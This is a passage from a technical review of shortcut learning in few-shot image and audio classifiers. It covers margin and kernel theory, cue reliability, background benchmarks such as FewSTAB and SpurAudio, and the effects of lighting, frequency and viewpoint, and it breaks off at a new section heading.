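$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{cue}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1$$

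If r is 0.04, the cue's weight is at least 0.6, and swapping the cue lowers a margin of 1 to −0.2 or less. If r is close to 1, the weight must be close to zero. In the experiment with handwritten digits, accuracy on images with the cue reversed fell steadily as the cue became more reliable in training.

The theory fits a linear layer on a frozen backbone better than it fits a whole network, but several of its assumptions remain doubtful. Backbone features rarely keep the cue separate, the core features may not determine the class, and people often stop training early. Nagarajan and colleagues also point out that the lower bound is positive only if the cue is large or a rule based on core features needs large weights. This condition matters for small support sets because, with five images per class, such a rule may need only small weights. The theorem then guarantees a serious failure only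 when the backbone makes the cue prominent.

The same argument suggests why more shots can make the classifier more fragile. Suppose the cue has a size of 1.5, and additional photographs reduce the core margin m from 2 to 1 because they include harder cases. The cue's share of the margin then rises from 36% to 69%. Before the photographs were added, the classifier would still have been right about one of the examples nearest the decision boundary if its cue were swapped. Now it would be wrong.

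### Slow correction and regularisation

Even when the maximum-margin rule ignores the cue, training may take a very long time to reach that rule. Nagarajan and colleagues call this statistical skew. If the weights start at zero, the first training step moves them in the direction of the average of y·x over the training examples. When the classes are the same size, this average is half the difference between the two prototypes, so the weights first point in the same direction as those of the prototype classifier.

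If a share p of the examples has the usual cue, this first step changes the cue's weight in proportion to (2p − 1)B. Later steps correct it, because the exceptions now have the largest errors. But all the errors are shrinking, and so are the corrections. In the simplest case, with one core feature and a cue of the same size, Nagarajan and colleagues solved the equations exactly for an exponential loss. After training time t, the margin is M = ln(1 + 2pt) on examples with the usual cue and E = ln(1 + 2qt) on the exceptions, where q = 1 − p is the share of exceptions. The ratio of the cue's weight to the core weight is then

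$$\frac{M-E}{M+E}$$

For p = 0.9 the ratio starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.46 at t = 10, 0.17 at t = 1,000 and 0.08 at t = 1,000,000.

They tested this on neural networks by making two copies of every image, one with each cue, and then duplicating the copies with the usual cue until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Duplicates don't change which boundary is furthest from the examples, so they add no geometric skew. The networks still relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced set. The problem is worse in a support set without any exceptions, because no example ever pushes the cue's weight back down.

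With so few examples, one can also compute the best linear rule directly instead of training for a long time. But such methods usually add regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which can by itself make the rule rely on a cue. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse linear regression in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, where the label depends only on the core feature but a cue is correlated with that feature. Without regularisation, and with at least as many examples as features, the fitted rule does not rely on the cue on average. With regularisation it does, because spreading the weight over two correlated features makes the penalty smaller.

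With unlimited data and a correlation of 0.9 between the core feature and the cue, regression without a penalty gives them weights of 1 and 0. A penalty of 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.73 and 0.23, and a penalty of 1 changes them to about 0.37 and 0.28.

Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the penalty with the lowest error on matched data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the cue. Tuning the penalty on ordinary validation images therefore tends to select a rule that uses the cue. Their theory is the closest to a linear layer on fixed features, but its reassuring part doesn't carry over to few-shot learning, where features usually far outnumber examples. In a related model, they show that more adjustable weights than the data requires act like additional regularisation.

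### Simple features

Another explanation is that networks learn simple features and then stop. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. A feature that separates the classes at a single threshold needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

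In one experiment, Shah and colleagues joined two small pictures, one above the other. The upper one showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and the lower one a car or a truck, with 0 always paired with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard networks trained on 50,000 such images reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced their accuracy to chance, but shuffling the vehicles made no difference. The networks had not used the vehicles, although one of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

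A network can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features are more accurate. Shah and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data in which a feature with a single threshold could predict the class 95% of the time, while several banded features could each predict it perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature and got about 95% right. After the researchers removed it, the same networks learned the banded features and reached 100%. This differs from the maximum-margin explanation, in which a classifier spreads its weight over every feature that helps.

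Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, but the proof requires the number of examples to be at least on the order of the square of the number of inputs, or roughly 260,000 examples for 512 inputs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noted that the earlier evidence came from partly artificial data. They gave a more general definition of simplicity bias and further results for the same type of network.

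LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, worked out how a simple cue can hold back a harder core feature during training. In their task the class depends on whether two inputs are equal or different, so neither input says anything about the class by itself. A third input is the cue and usually matches the class directly. At the start, the network's weights for both kinds of feature grow, but the cue has a large head start. Each example then affects training in proportion to

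$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\text{margin}}}$$

which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.05 at 3, and less than 0.01 at 5. Once the cue gives most examples a large margin, they hardly affect training any more, and the core feature stops growing. This is one motive for trying generative classifiers, which have to model the whole input of each class. In the limit of many inputs, the network's accuracy goes to 100% on examples with the usual cue and to 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the core feature if the cue were absent.

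The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with a larger share, the network eventually learned the core feature but also kept the cue, in a separate group of neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a simplified formula for how long the core feature takes to catch up. If its weight starts at 0.01, the formula gives about 13 units of time with 10% exceptions, 59 with 1% and 404 with 0.1%.

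These results apply mainly to training the backbone or fine-tuning the whole network. A linear layer on frozen features can't learn a boundary with several pieces, so every feature it can use is equally simple by Shah and colleagues' definition. The effect on the few-shot classifier is indirect. If the backbone learned mostly simple features, the harder ones may be weak or missing when the classifier is trained on the support set. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof also assumes large batches of new examples at every step, not repeated training on the same ten photographs.

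### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel gives a more general way to calculate which features a network learns quickly. For any two inputs, it measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output for the other. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output over all the inputs that training changes independently of each other. Each has an eigenvalue λ, which sets its speed. With squared error and a fixed kernel, the part of the error that follows a given eigenfunction shrinks over time as

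$$e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

where η is the learning rate. In a real network the kernel changes during training, so theorists usually assume an infinitely wide network, in which it stays fixed. A linear layer on a frozen backbone needs no such assumption. Its kernel is just the inner product of the two inputs' features, and it never changes.

In the mug example, if 90% of the photographs show a mug on its usual table, the two eigenvalues are about 9.7 and 0.34. The larger one belongs to a pattern based mostly on the table and the smaller one to a pattern based mostly on the shape, so training learns the shape pattern about 29 times more slowly. If every photograph shows the usual table, the eigenvalues are 10 and 0. Training then learns only one fixed mixture of table and shape, and more training cannot change its proportions.

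Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks on data that forms several clusters, most of which share a superficial cue. They proved that features matching the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the cue first. They also found that the cue keeps a large influence after training has finished. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles and have length 1, the final weight for a cluster is

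$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2+\pi}$$

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the average variance within clusters. With a variance of 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. So the imbalance lasts because images within a group differ from each other, which real images always do.

This also shows that the maximum margin can't be the whole explanation. One proposed remedy penalises large outputs so that training doesn't keep increasing the margin. Lim and colleagues prove that, as this penalty grows, the boundary approaches the one given by squared error, which still depends on the cue.

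Their evidence from larger networks is weaker. They tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on photographs of faces and of birds in front of water or land, and found that the "shortcut" labels matched the top eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions, so some agreement was to be expected. The theory also assumes bell-shaped clusters and a very large number of examples, whereas a support set of ten images will often contain no members of a cluster that makes up 5% of the data.

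### How reliable does the cue have to be?

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, measured how a cue's reliability affects linear classifiers on frozen features. They laid a faint texture over each of a set of small photographs from ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and varied how often the texture matched the class during training from one classifier to the next. They then tested each classifier on images whose texture matched the class as often as in training, and on images with another class's texture. The table gives averages over six pretrained backbones and the raw pixels.

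| Texture matched the class in training | Accuracy, textures as in training | Accuracy, conflicting textures | Answers that followed a conflicting texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

As the texture became more reliable, the classifiers did better on the matched test and worse on conflicting images. By far the largest drop came between 75% and 100% reliability, when the last exceptions disappeared. This agrees with the theories above, in which only exceptions push learning away from the cue. The experiment did not vary the number of examples, but small support sets often have no exceptions even when the cue is imperfect. If 95% of all images carry the usual cue, a support set with five images from each of two classes has a 60% chance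 of containing no exceptions.

A weaker texture reduced the damage but did not remove it. When Park and colleagues mixed in the texture at 15% strength instead of the usual 35%, accuracy on conflicting images still fell from 70.4% to 28.2% as the texture went from predicting the class at chance to predicting it perfectly. Degrading the training images did not help, because the texture still predicted the class. With a vision transformer as the backbone, a classifier trained with a texture that matched the class half the time scored 89.4% on the matched test and 72.5% on conflicting images. A classifier trained on degraded images with a texture that always matched scored 89.1% and 3.7%.

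Park and colleagues attribute their results to how reliable a cue is early in learning. For a linear layer on a frozen backbone, "early" has little meaning, because regularised logistic regression has the same single best solution whatever the order of the examples. The cue's reliability across the whole support set matters instead. Order could matter when they trained entire networks, but the benefit of starting with uninformative textures did not last. Networks that first learned from images with chance-level textures classified 30.5% of conflicting images correctly. This fell to 4.7% after one further pass through images on which the texture always matched, and to zero after 48 passes.

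## What happens when the background changes?

Researchers knew that backgrounds could mislead ordinary image classifiers before they tested few-shot classifiers for this. Beery, Van Horn and Perona used pictures from camera traps, which photograph passing animals from a fixed spot, in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). Classifiers trained on pictures from some cameras did worse on the same kinds of animals in pictures from new cameras. Xiao and colleagues separated objects from their backgrounds in *Noise or Signal* (2020) and found that classifiers use the background as well as the object. Using the background helped on an ordinary test, because pictures of the same class tend to have similar backgrounds.

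Luo, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning*, argue that the camera-trap result involves no superficial cue. Each camera photographs several species against one background, so the background doesn't help tell them apart, and training should teach the classifier to ignore it. On this view, the classifier fails at a new camera only because the scenery is unfamiliar. That is right if every camera records the species in about the same proportions, but if most otter pictures come from one camera by a river, the river predicts otters. This problem is more likely with a few-shot classifier, since all five of its otter pictures may come from that camera.

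### Cropping out the background

To find out how backgrounds affect few-shot classifiers, Luo and colleagues hand-cropped mini-ImageNet pictures to a rectangle around the object. They cropped 100 pictures from each of 27 base classes and 40 from each of the 20 test classes. They then trained the same type of network on the original pictures, on the cropped ones, or on a mixture in which each picture had an even chance of appearing cropped. They tested each version on 5-way tasks made from original pictures and on 5-way tasks in which both the support and the query pictures were cropped.

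They used two training methods, prototypical networks and a cosine classifier. The cosine classifier learns the base classes in the ordinary way but compares feature vectors only by direction. For new classes, it uses class averages, as prototypical networks do.

| Method | Training pictures | 1-shot, original | 1-shot, cropped | 5-shot, original | 5-shot, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine classifier | Original | 45.3% | 49.0% | 62.7% | 66.8% |
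| Cosine classifier | Cropped | 44.8% | 52.2% | 60.9% | 68.7% |
| Cosine classifier | Mixed | 46.0% | 51.9% | 62.9% | 69.0% |
| Prototypical networks | Original | 40.6% | 44.2% | 52.7% | 56.8% |
| Prototypical networks | Cropped | 40.3% | 46.9% | 53.3% | 61.2% |
| Prototypical networks | Mixed | 45.3% | 50.7% | 59.2% | 65.0% |

Cropping the test pictures raised accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 3.7 to 7.9 points. Xiao and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary classifiers. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the change of classes between training and testing. A backbone may learn that branches go with birds, but this does not help it tell guitars from lions, and it may cause mistakes when a lion lies under a tree.

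However, cropping also makes the object larger, which may account for some of the improvement. The network scales every picture to 84 by 84 pixels, so an object that filled a quarter of the original picture fills most of the cropped one. The results for individual classes suggest that size and clutter matter. On original pictures, the cosine classifier trained on crops was 12 points worse at recognising malamutes than the one trained on originals, and 10 points worse at golden retrievers. It had not been trained to find small dogs in busy scenes. Training on the mixture avoided most of this loss. Luo and colleagues then designed an algorithm, COSOC, that looks for the objects automatically.

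Cropping also changed which of two backbones looked better. When both were trained on all the base classes, the cosine classifier's backbone reached 80.2% accuracy on 5-shot tasks with the original pictures. A backbone trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match two altered views of the same picture, reached 78.1%. On cropped pictures, the contrastive backbone did better, with 85.1% against 82.9%. Someone choosing by the usual test, on uncropped pictures, would therefore have picked the backbone that was worse at recognising the objects on their own.

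### The same class in another context

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) built *MetaCoCo* to test what happens when an object appears in front of a different background, which cropping doesn't show. They searched the web for combinations of a class and a context, such as "dog on grass", and kept only the pictures that two annotators agreed on. The collection has about 175,000 pictures of 100 classes in 155 contexts. The 64 classes with the most pictures serve as base classes and another 20 as test classes.

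Few-shot methods get low scores on this collection. For example, prototypical networks with a ResNet-12 backbone reach 59.5% with five labelled examples per class. Zhang and colleagues take these low scores as evidence that existing methods can't cope with superficial cues, but the scores may also be low because the test classes include coats, sweaters, dresses and T-shirts, which are easy to confuse in any setting.

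They also used CLIP, which scores the similarity of a picture and a text, to measure how well the pictures match their class names. The average score was 0.142, compared with 0.211 for mini-ImageNet, and they attribute the difference to distracting contexts. But a collection of only cars scored 0.164, so a low similarity can have other causes.

A comparison within the collection is better evidence. Zhang and colleagues made some tasks in which the support and query pictures have the same contexts and others in which the contexts differ. Both kinds of task use the same classes and source of pictures, so similar-looking clothes and labelling mistakes should lower both scores about equally. The few-shot methods did better when the contexts matched, as expected if they were using the context.

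Even so, this comparison doesn't isolate the background, because many of the contexts are properties of the object. Zhang and colleagues sorted all 3,080 pictures of trousers by colour, shade or length, and their contexts for doors include "wood", "glass", "open" and "closed". A classifier that learns from wooden doors and then fails on glass ones was probably trained on too few kinds of door. Wood probably isn't a superficial cue in the way that the desk under a mug is.

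The tasks also don't distinguish between a new context, like the grey table in the mug example, and one that appeared with another class in the support set.

### Adverse tasks from ordinary photographs

FewSTAB, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, makes this distinction with existing collections of photographs. A captioning model describes every test picture, and a program keeps the nouns and adjectives as the picture's attributes. The 20 test classes of mini-ImageNet yielded 1,111 different attributes. For each task, FewSTAB picks five classes at random and one attribute for each, say "blue" for vases and "green" for bowls. The support pictures of a class all have its attribute and none of the other four. The query pictures lack their own class's attribute and, if enough such pictures exist, have another class's attribute, as a green vase does. Among the pictures that qualify as queries,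 FewSTAB chooses those with few other common attributes, so that the classifier has few cues besides the object.

Zheng and colleagues score classifiers by their worst-class accuracy. In each task they find the class with the lowest accuracy, and they average these lowest values over all the tasks:

$$\text{worst-class accuracy}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{c} A_{t,c}$$

Here T is the number of tasks (3,000), and A is the share of query pictures of class c that the classifier gets right in task t. Worst-class accuracy is much lower than ordinary accuracy even without adverse selection. On random 5-way 5-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet, prototypical networks had an ordinary accuracy of 74.5% and a worst-class accuracy of 52.0%. Much of this difference is due to chance, because each class has only 15 query pictures. Even if all five classes were equally easy, the worst would average about 61%.

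On the adverse tasks, the worst-class accuracy of prototypical networks fell from 52.0% to 32.1%. Newer methods had the same problem. BECLR, from 2024, fell from 55.2% to 37.3%.

The next table gives the average drop, in percentage points, for ten methods on 5-shot tasks. TieredImageNet is a larger collection of everyday classes, and the classes in CUB-200 are bird species. The last column is a control in which the support pictures were chosen at random, but FewSTAB still selected the query pictures by the full procedure.

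| Collection | Class's own cue absent | Another class's cue may be present | Full procedure | Full procedure, but random support set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet | 5.1 | 13.3 | 15.1 | 6.7 |
| tieredImageNet | 10.9 | 24.2 | 26.1 | 15.8 |
| CUB-200 | 4.8 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 7.9 |

On all three collections, the drop was more than twice as large when query pictures could have another class's cue as when they only lacked their own. This agrees with the mug example.

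The control shows that the planted cues explain only part of the drop. With a random support set, where "blue" was not deliberately paired with vases, worst-class accuracy still fell by 6.7 points on mini-ImageNet, presumably because FewSTAB tends to select query pictures that are unusual for their class or hard to recognise anyway. The further drop of 7 to 10 points with a planted cue is better evidence that the classifiers rely on it. This may still understate the effect of a perfect cue, because the captions are unreliable. On mini-ImageNet, the captioning model found only about a third of the attributes that a second model found.

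On these collections, the ten methods ranked in nearly the same order by worst-class accuracy on adverse tasks as on random ones. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 means exactly the same order. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the ranking changes somewhat with five shots, but the correlation for mini-ImageNet is still 0.95 in that setting.

A small drop isn't necessarily a good sign either, because accuracy may have been low to begin with. BOIL, a method that adjusts only the backbone to each task, lost just 2.1 points on mini-ImageNet, but its worst-class accuracy on random tasks was only 15.2%.

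### Sounds with separate backgrounds

It's hard to change only the background of a photograph. This is easier with sound, because one can add together separate recordings of a target and a background. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) used recordings from five public collections to pair each of 38 target sounds with four unrelated backgrounds. For example, they combined a pig with church bells, an idling engine, rain or a siren. The background is 8 decibels quieter than the target, or about a sixth of its power, which is typical of noisy everyday places. Annotators discarded unclear mixtures and kept 16,378 of about 50,000.

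In a matched task, the support and query recordings of each class have the same backgrounds. In a mismatched task, the backgrounds change and overlap between classes, so a pig recording in the query set may have a background sound that accompanied another class in the support set.

The table gives the accuracy of prototype classifiers on 5-way tasks. Abu Ayoub and colleagues trained the first two backbones on their own base classes. The other four are large networks that others had already trained, and the team kept them frozen. CLAP learned from sounds paired with text, AudioMAE by filling in hidden parts of recordings, and AST from labelled recordings. Qwen2-Audio is a language model with seven billion parameters that also accepts sound.

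| Backbone | 1-shot, matched | 1-shot, mismatched | 5-shot, matched | 5-shot, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv64 (four layers) | 52.1% | 49.8% | 71.9% | 61.2% |
| ResNet-12 | 59.5% | 55.5% | 79.3% | 68.9% |
| CLAP | 89.0% | 85.2% | 95.3% | 87.0% |
| AudioMAE | 79.3% | 68.4% | 93.1% | 80.0% |
| AST | 88.1% | 83.7% | 95.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 81.7% | 75.3% | 94.7% | 85.0% |

The gap was 2 to 11 percentage points with one shot and 8 to 13 with five. The large networks were far more accurate than the small ones, but most had gaps about as wide. With CLAP and five shots, changing the background nearly tripled the error rate, from 4.7% to 13.0%.

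In Abu Ayoub and colleagues' one-shot results for the Conv64 backbone, this gap ranged from −1.6 to 7.6 points across methods. It was slightly negative for three methods, but too small to distinguish from random variation. It's therefore safer to say that some methods had no measurable gap with a single example than to conclude, as the paper does, that every few-shot method has one at every number of shots.

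The backgrounds probably caused the gaps. In further tests, when the query recordings had no background, accuracy was higher than in the mismatched tasks but lower than in the matched ones. Louder backgrounds widened the gap, as did a harder version of the mismatched tasks in which every background from a class's support recordings also appeared in the query recordings of the other classes.

The benchmark has only eight test classes, including crows, chainsaws, coughing and sneezing, so the results may not hold for other sounds. The mixtures also lack the echoes and spatial cues of recordings made on location.

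### Which decision rules cope best?

Because the large networks were frozen, Abu Ayoub and colleagues could compare decision rules on the same features. Some of these rules are transductive, meaning they classify the whole unlabelled query set together instead of one recording at a time. The table shows results for 5-shot tasks.

| Decision rule | Uses the whole query set | CLAP, matched | CLAP, mismatched | Gap with CLAP | Gap with Qwen2-Audio |
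|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | No | 95.3% | 87.0% | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Linear layer | No | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Linear layer, directions only | No | 95.3% | 86.6% | 8.7 | 10.4 |
| Hela-VFA | No | 94.8% | 81.2% | 13.7 | 14.6 |
| BPA | Yes | 96.4% | 86.9% | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| LaplacianShot | Yes | 95.5% | 90.5% | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| BD-CSPN | Yes | 95.8% | 93.1% | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| Proto-LP | Yes | 97.4% | 95.7% | 1.8 | 1.5 |

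Proto-LP did best by a wide margin. It links recordings with similar features and passes labels along these links, both from the support set to the queries and between queries. In the mismatched tasks, the backgrounds overlap between classes, so the target sound is probably the clearest similarity between queries of the same class. A recording of a pig with a siren in the background can then get its label through other pig recordings, even if the siren makes it resemble a different class in the support set.

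But this needs many unlabelled recordings at once, so it can't help someone who has to identify each sound as it arrives. The query set in these tests also contained exactly ten recordings of each of the five classes, and real collections are seldom so balanced. BPA also uses the whole query set, yet it had a wider gap than plain prototypes.

Proto-LP also depends on a backbone that already groups the target sounds well. With wav2vec 2.0, a network designed for speech, its accuracy fell from 47.7% to 36.6%. With Conv64, its 5-shot gap was only 2 points, but it got 54.6% of the mismatched queries right, while prototypical networks got 61.2% despite a much wider gap.

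Among the rules that classify one recording at a time, DN4 looked promising on the smaller networks. It compares many local parts of two recordings instead of a single summary of each. With ResNet-12, it reached 84.1% accuracy on matched 5-shot tasks and 78.4% on mismatched ones, the best of the methods tested on that network. This advantage disappeared with the large networks. DN4's gap between matched and mismatched tasks was 9.1 points with CLAP, and its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 67.2% with BEATS, another pretrained network.

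Abu Ayoub and colleagues explain the differences between rules geometrically. Adding a background to a clean sound shortened its feature vector considerably but hardly changed its direction. For one backbone, the average length fell from 79.6 to 51.0, while the cosine similarity to the clean class average fell only from 0.905 to 0.880. They conclude that a rule should ignore length and compare directions.

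The results only partly fit this explanation. With Conv64, the 5-shot gap was 6.0 points for a linear layer that compares directions and 12.7 for an ordinary one. But with ResNet-12, CLAP and Qwen2-Audio, comparing directions made the gap slightly wider. Abu Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that in deeper networks the background also affects direction. Shortening alone also can't explain why only mismatched queries do badly, because matched queries contain a background too, so their vectors should also be shorter than those of clean sounds.

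### Why does the gap often grow with more examples?

With prototypes, the gap between matched and mismatched accuracy was wider with five shots than with one for all six backbones in the table above. The additional examples improved both scores, but they improved matched accuracy more, so it became a less reliable guide to how well the classifier would do elsewhere. With Conv64, going from one shot to five raised matched accuracy from 52.1% to 71.9% and mismatched accuracy from 49.8% to 61.2%.

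One reason is that more examples cover more of the usual backgrounds. Suppose a class occurs equally often with each of four backgrounds. In a matched task, a single support recording shares its background with only a quarter of the queries. With five support recordings, the chance that a given query's background is among them is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5\approx 0.76$$

Averaging may also contribute, since it weakens accidental features but not a planted cue that all five examples share. It doesn't weaken the core feature either, which is why accuracy still improves.

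Part of the growth in the accuracy drop can also come from a higher starting accuracy. On mini-ImageNet, FewSTAB's adverse tasks lowered the worst-class accuracy of prototypical networks by 7.9 points with one shot and 19.9 with five. But worst-class accuracy on random tasks was only 22.0% with one shot, compared with 52.0% with five. Relative to those scores, the drops were 36% and 38%, which are nearly the same.

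Guessing gives 20% accuracy on SpurAudio, so a similar correction is to measure how much of the advantage over guessing is lost. With Conv64, the mismatched backgrounds removed 7% of this advantage with one shot and 21% with five. With CLAP, they removed 6% and 11%. AudioMAE was the only one of the six backbones for which this share didn't grow, staying at about 18%. So for most of these backbones, the larger advantage over guessing with five shots doesn't explain all of the growth in the accuracy drop.

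Abu Ayoub and colleagues tried three methods with up to ten shots and found that the gap widened at first, then levelled off.

In the cropping experiment, which had no planted cue, the benefit of removing the background didn't grow much with more shots. For the cosine classifier trained on original pictures, it rose from 3.7 points with one shot to 4.0 with five. When Luo and colleagues trained on all the base classes, it fell from 4.0 to 2.6 points. This fits the earlier distinction between accidental and systematic cues.

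### Is it wrong to use the background?

One objection to these tests is that backgrounds often carry real information. A blurred grey bird over the open sea is more likely to be a gull than a pigeon, so the sea is useful evidence. Xiao and colleagues found that backgrounds help ordinary classifiers. The usual background also helped in SpurAudio, where queries with no background scored lower than matched queries.

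The cropping experiment seems to contradict this, because removing the background improved results on ordinary mini-ImageNet tasks, which are also matched tests. The likely reason is that backgrounds in mini-ImageNet are less consistent. Each class in SpurAudio has only four backgrounds, whereas a few photographs of lions are little help in predicting where the next lion will be. The two experiments also removed backgrounds differently. Luo and colleagues cropped both the support and query pictures, while SpurAudio compared clean queries with support recordings that still had backgrounds, which may have lowered the score on clean queries.

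Whether it pays to use the background depends on how often it will mislead. Take the prototype classifier with CLAP, which gets 95.3% of matched and 87.0% of mismatched recordings right, and compare it with an imaginary classifier that ignores the background and gets 93% of both right. If a share m of the recordings is mismatched, the two are equally accurate when

$$95.3-8.3\,m=93$$

which gives m ≈ 0.28. The classifier that uses the background is better on average as long as fewer than about 28% of the recordings are mismatched. But its mistakes are concentrated in those recordings, which matters if they all come from one place or one user.

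FewSTAB and SpurAudio can't measure this share, because both create mismatches on purpose. Their results show how much harm a misleading background can do, but not how often a user will encounter one. The support set is also a poor guide, because a small one may contain no exceptions even if they are fairly common elsewhere.

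## What happens when lighting, viewpoint or framing changes?

Unlike a change of background, a change in lighting, viewpoint or framing alters how the object itself looks in the image. The classifier may therefore fail to detect the core feature as well as any superficial cue.

A pixel's value is roughly the light falling on a surface multiplied by the share that the surface reflects. A dimmer lamp lowers all the values by the same factor, which a network can cancel fairly easily. Moving the lamp is harder to cancel because it brightens one side of a mug, darkens the other and casts shadows, whose edges can look like the edges of objects. A new viewpoint hides some surfaces and shows others. From directly above, for example, the straight mug and the round one may both look like circles. Changing the framing mostly moves the same pixels to new positions, but it also adds or removes a strip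 at the border.

Any of these can be a superficial cue, for instance if someone photographs one mug in the morning and the other in the evening. But they can also cause mistakes without going with a class. Suppose someone takes all ten photographs in the morning, and evening light shifts the features f of every picture by the same amount d. A linear rule with weights w and constant b then gives the score

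$$w\cdot(f+d)+b=(w\cdot f+b)+w\cdot d$$

The change in lighting moves every score by w·d. If the straight mug scored 2 and the round one −2 in the morning, and the shift is 3, their evening scores are 5 and 1. Both are positive, so the classifier labels both mugs straight. Real shifts vary from picture to picture, but mistakes that all go in one direction are a reason to suspect the lighting.

### Light and broad patterns of brightness

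Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. The low-frequency patterns form broad gradients of brightness and colour, and the high-frequency patterns form fine detail. Uneven light and fog mainly affect the low frequencies, while blur mainly affects the high ones.

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied pictures in which fine texture largely determines the class, such as tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, then removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test pictures and trained it again. Accuracy on the ordinary test rose by up to 10 percentage points. This is surprising because a superficial cue normally helps when the test pictures resemble the training pictures. Shah and colleagues had seen the same effect in synthetic data.

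Light fog lowered the accuracy of the original classifiers by as much as 70 points, and removing the low frequencies recovered up to 40 points. Slight blur reduced their accuracy only a little, which makes sense if they were using little fine detail.

Low resolution made the problem worse. Şirin and colleagues measured the lowest frequency's contribution by how far accuracy fell when only that frequency was missing from the test pictures. For types of ground, the contribution rose from 28% at 224 by 224 pixels to 41% at 112 by 112 and 47% at 56 by 56. Shrinking a picture discards fine detail, so the classifier has less other information to use.

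Removing low frequencies is less useful with a pretrained backbone. It raised accuracy by up to 1.5 points on ordinary pictures of the ground and up to 4 points on corrupted ones with a linear layer on frozen DINOv2 features. With the larger DINOv3, it made no difference at first and then lowered accuracy, and with CLIP, accuracy fell sharply. Şirin and colleagues conclude that CLIP depends heavily on low frequencies. The filtered pictures may also have been too unlike CLIP's training data.

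These experiments used about 600 labelled training pictures for each type of ground, many more than a few-shot classifier has. The finding about resolution is the easiest to apply to such classifiers, because shrinking a picture removes detail before the picture reaches the backbone, however many labelled examples there are.

### Searching for a view that fails

Photographs rarely differ in only one respect, so Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) used computer graphics in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. They rendered about half a million pictures of 3D models from 11 categories. Ten numbers describe the camera, including its position, direction and field of view, and eleven describe each of up to four lights. They drew these numbers at random in the same way for every category. All objects had the same surface material and background, so no superficial cue was associated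 with any category.

They then looked for mistakes on slightly changed versions of pictures that a network had classified correctly. An evolutionary search renders these versions, keeps the changes that bring the network closest to a mistake, and varies those again. The camera and lights always stay within the range used in training. The table shows how often the search found a mistake by changing only the camera or only the lights.

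| Network | Accuracy on new pictures of the training objects | Mistake found by moving the camera | Mistake found by changing the lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| Data-efficient transformer (DeiT) | 63% | 85% | 51% |

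The changes were small. For ResNet-18, the average was 1.8% of the available range for the camera and 6.5% for the lights.

Like the worst support sets in the second section, these mistakes were found by deliberate search, so a random nudge of the camera would cause far fewer. The networks were also not very accurate. ResNet-18 got a quarter of ordinary test pictures wrong, and its mistakes were scattered over all camera positions. If neighbouring views were independent, trying five would turn up at least one mistake 76% of the time. They aren't independent, but the search can try many more than five.

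Even so, the experiment shows that a classifier can break under a small change without using any superficial cue. If a classifier fails in the evening, that failure alone doesn't show that it had learned the wrong feature.

Madan and colleagues think such mistakes occur because training examples rarely fall close to the boundary between classes. They tested this on an easy artificial task, in which each example is a list of random numbers and the two classes have separate ranges. Even networks with more than 99% accuracy misclassified inputs close to nearly every example they got right, until the training set became very large. Going from 20 numbers per example to 100 required almost 100 times as much data, and with 500 numbers even 10 million examples weren't enough. A few-shot classifier often uses at least 500 features and only a handful of examples. But the networks tested had five layers,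 and a linear layer on a good backbone is much more limited in where it can put the boundary.

### Unusual poses and rooms

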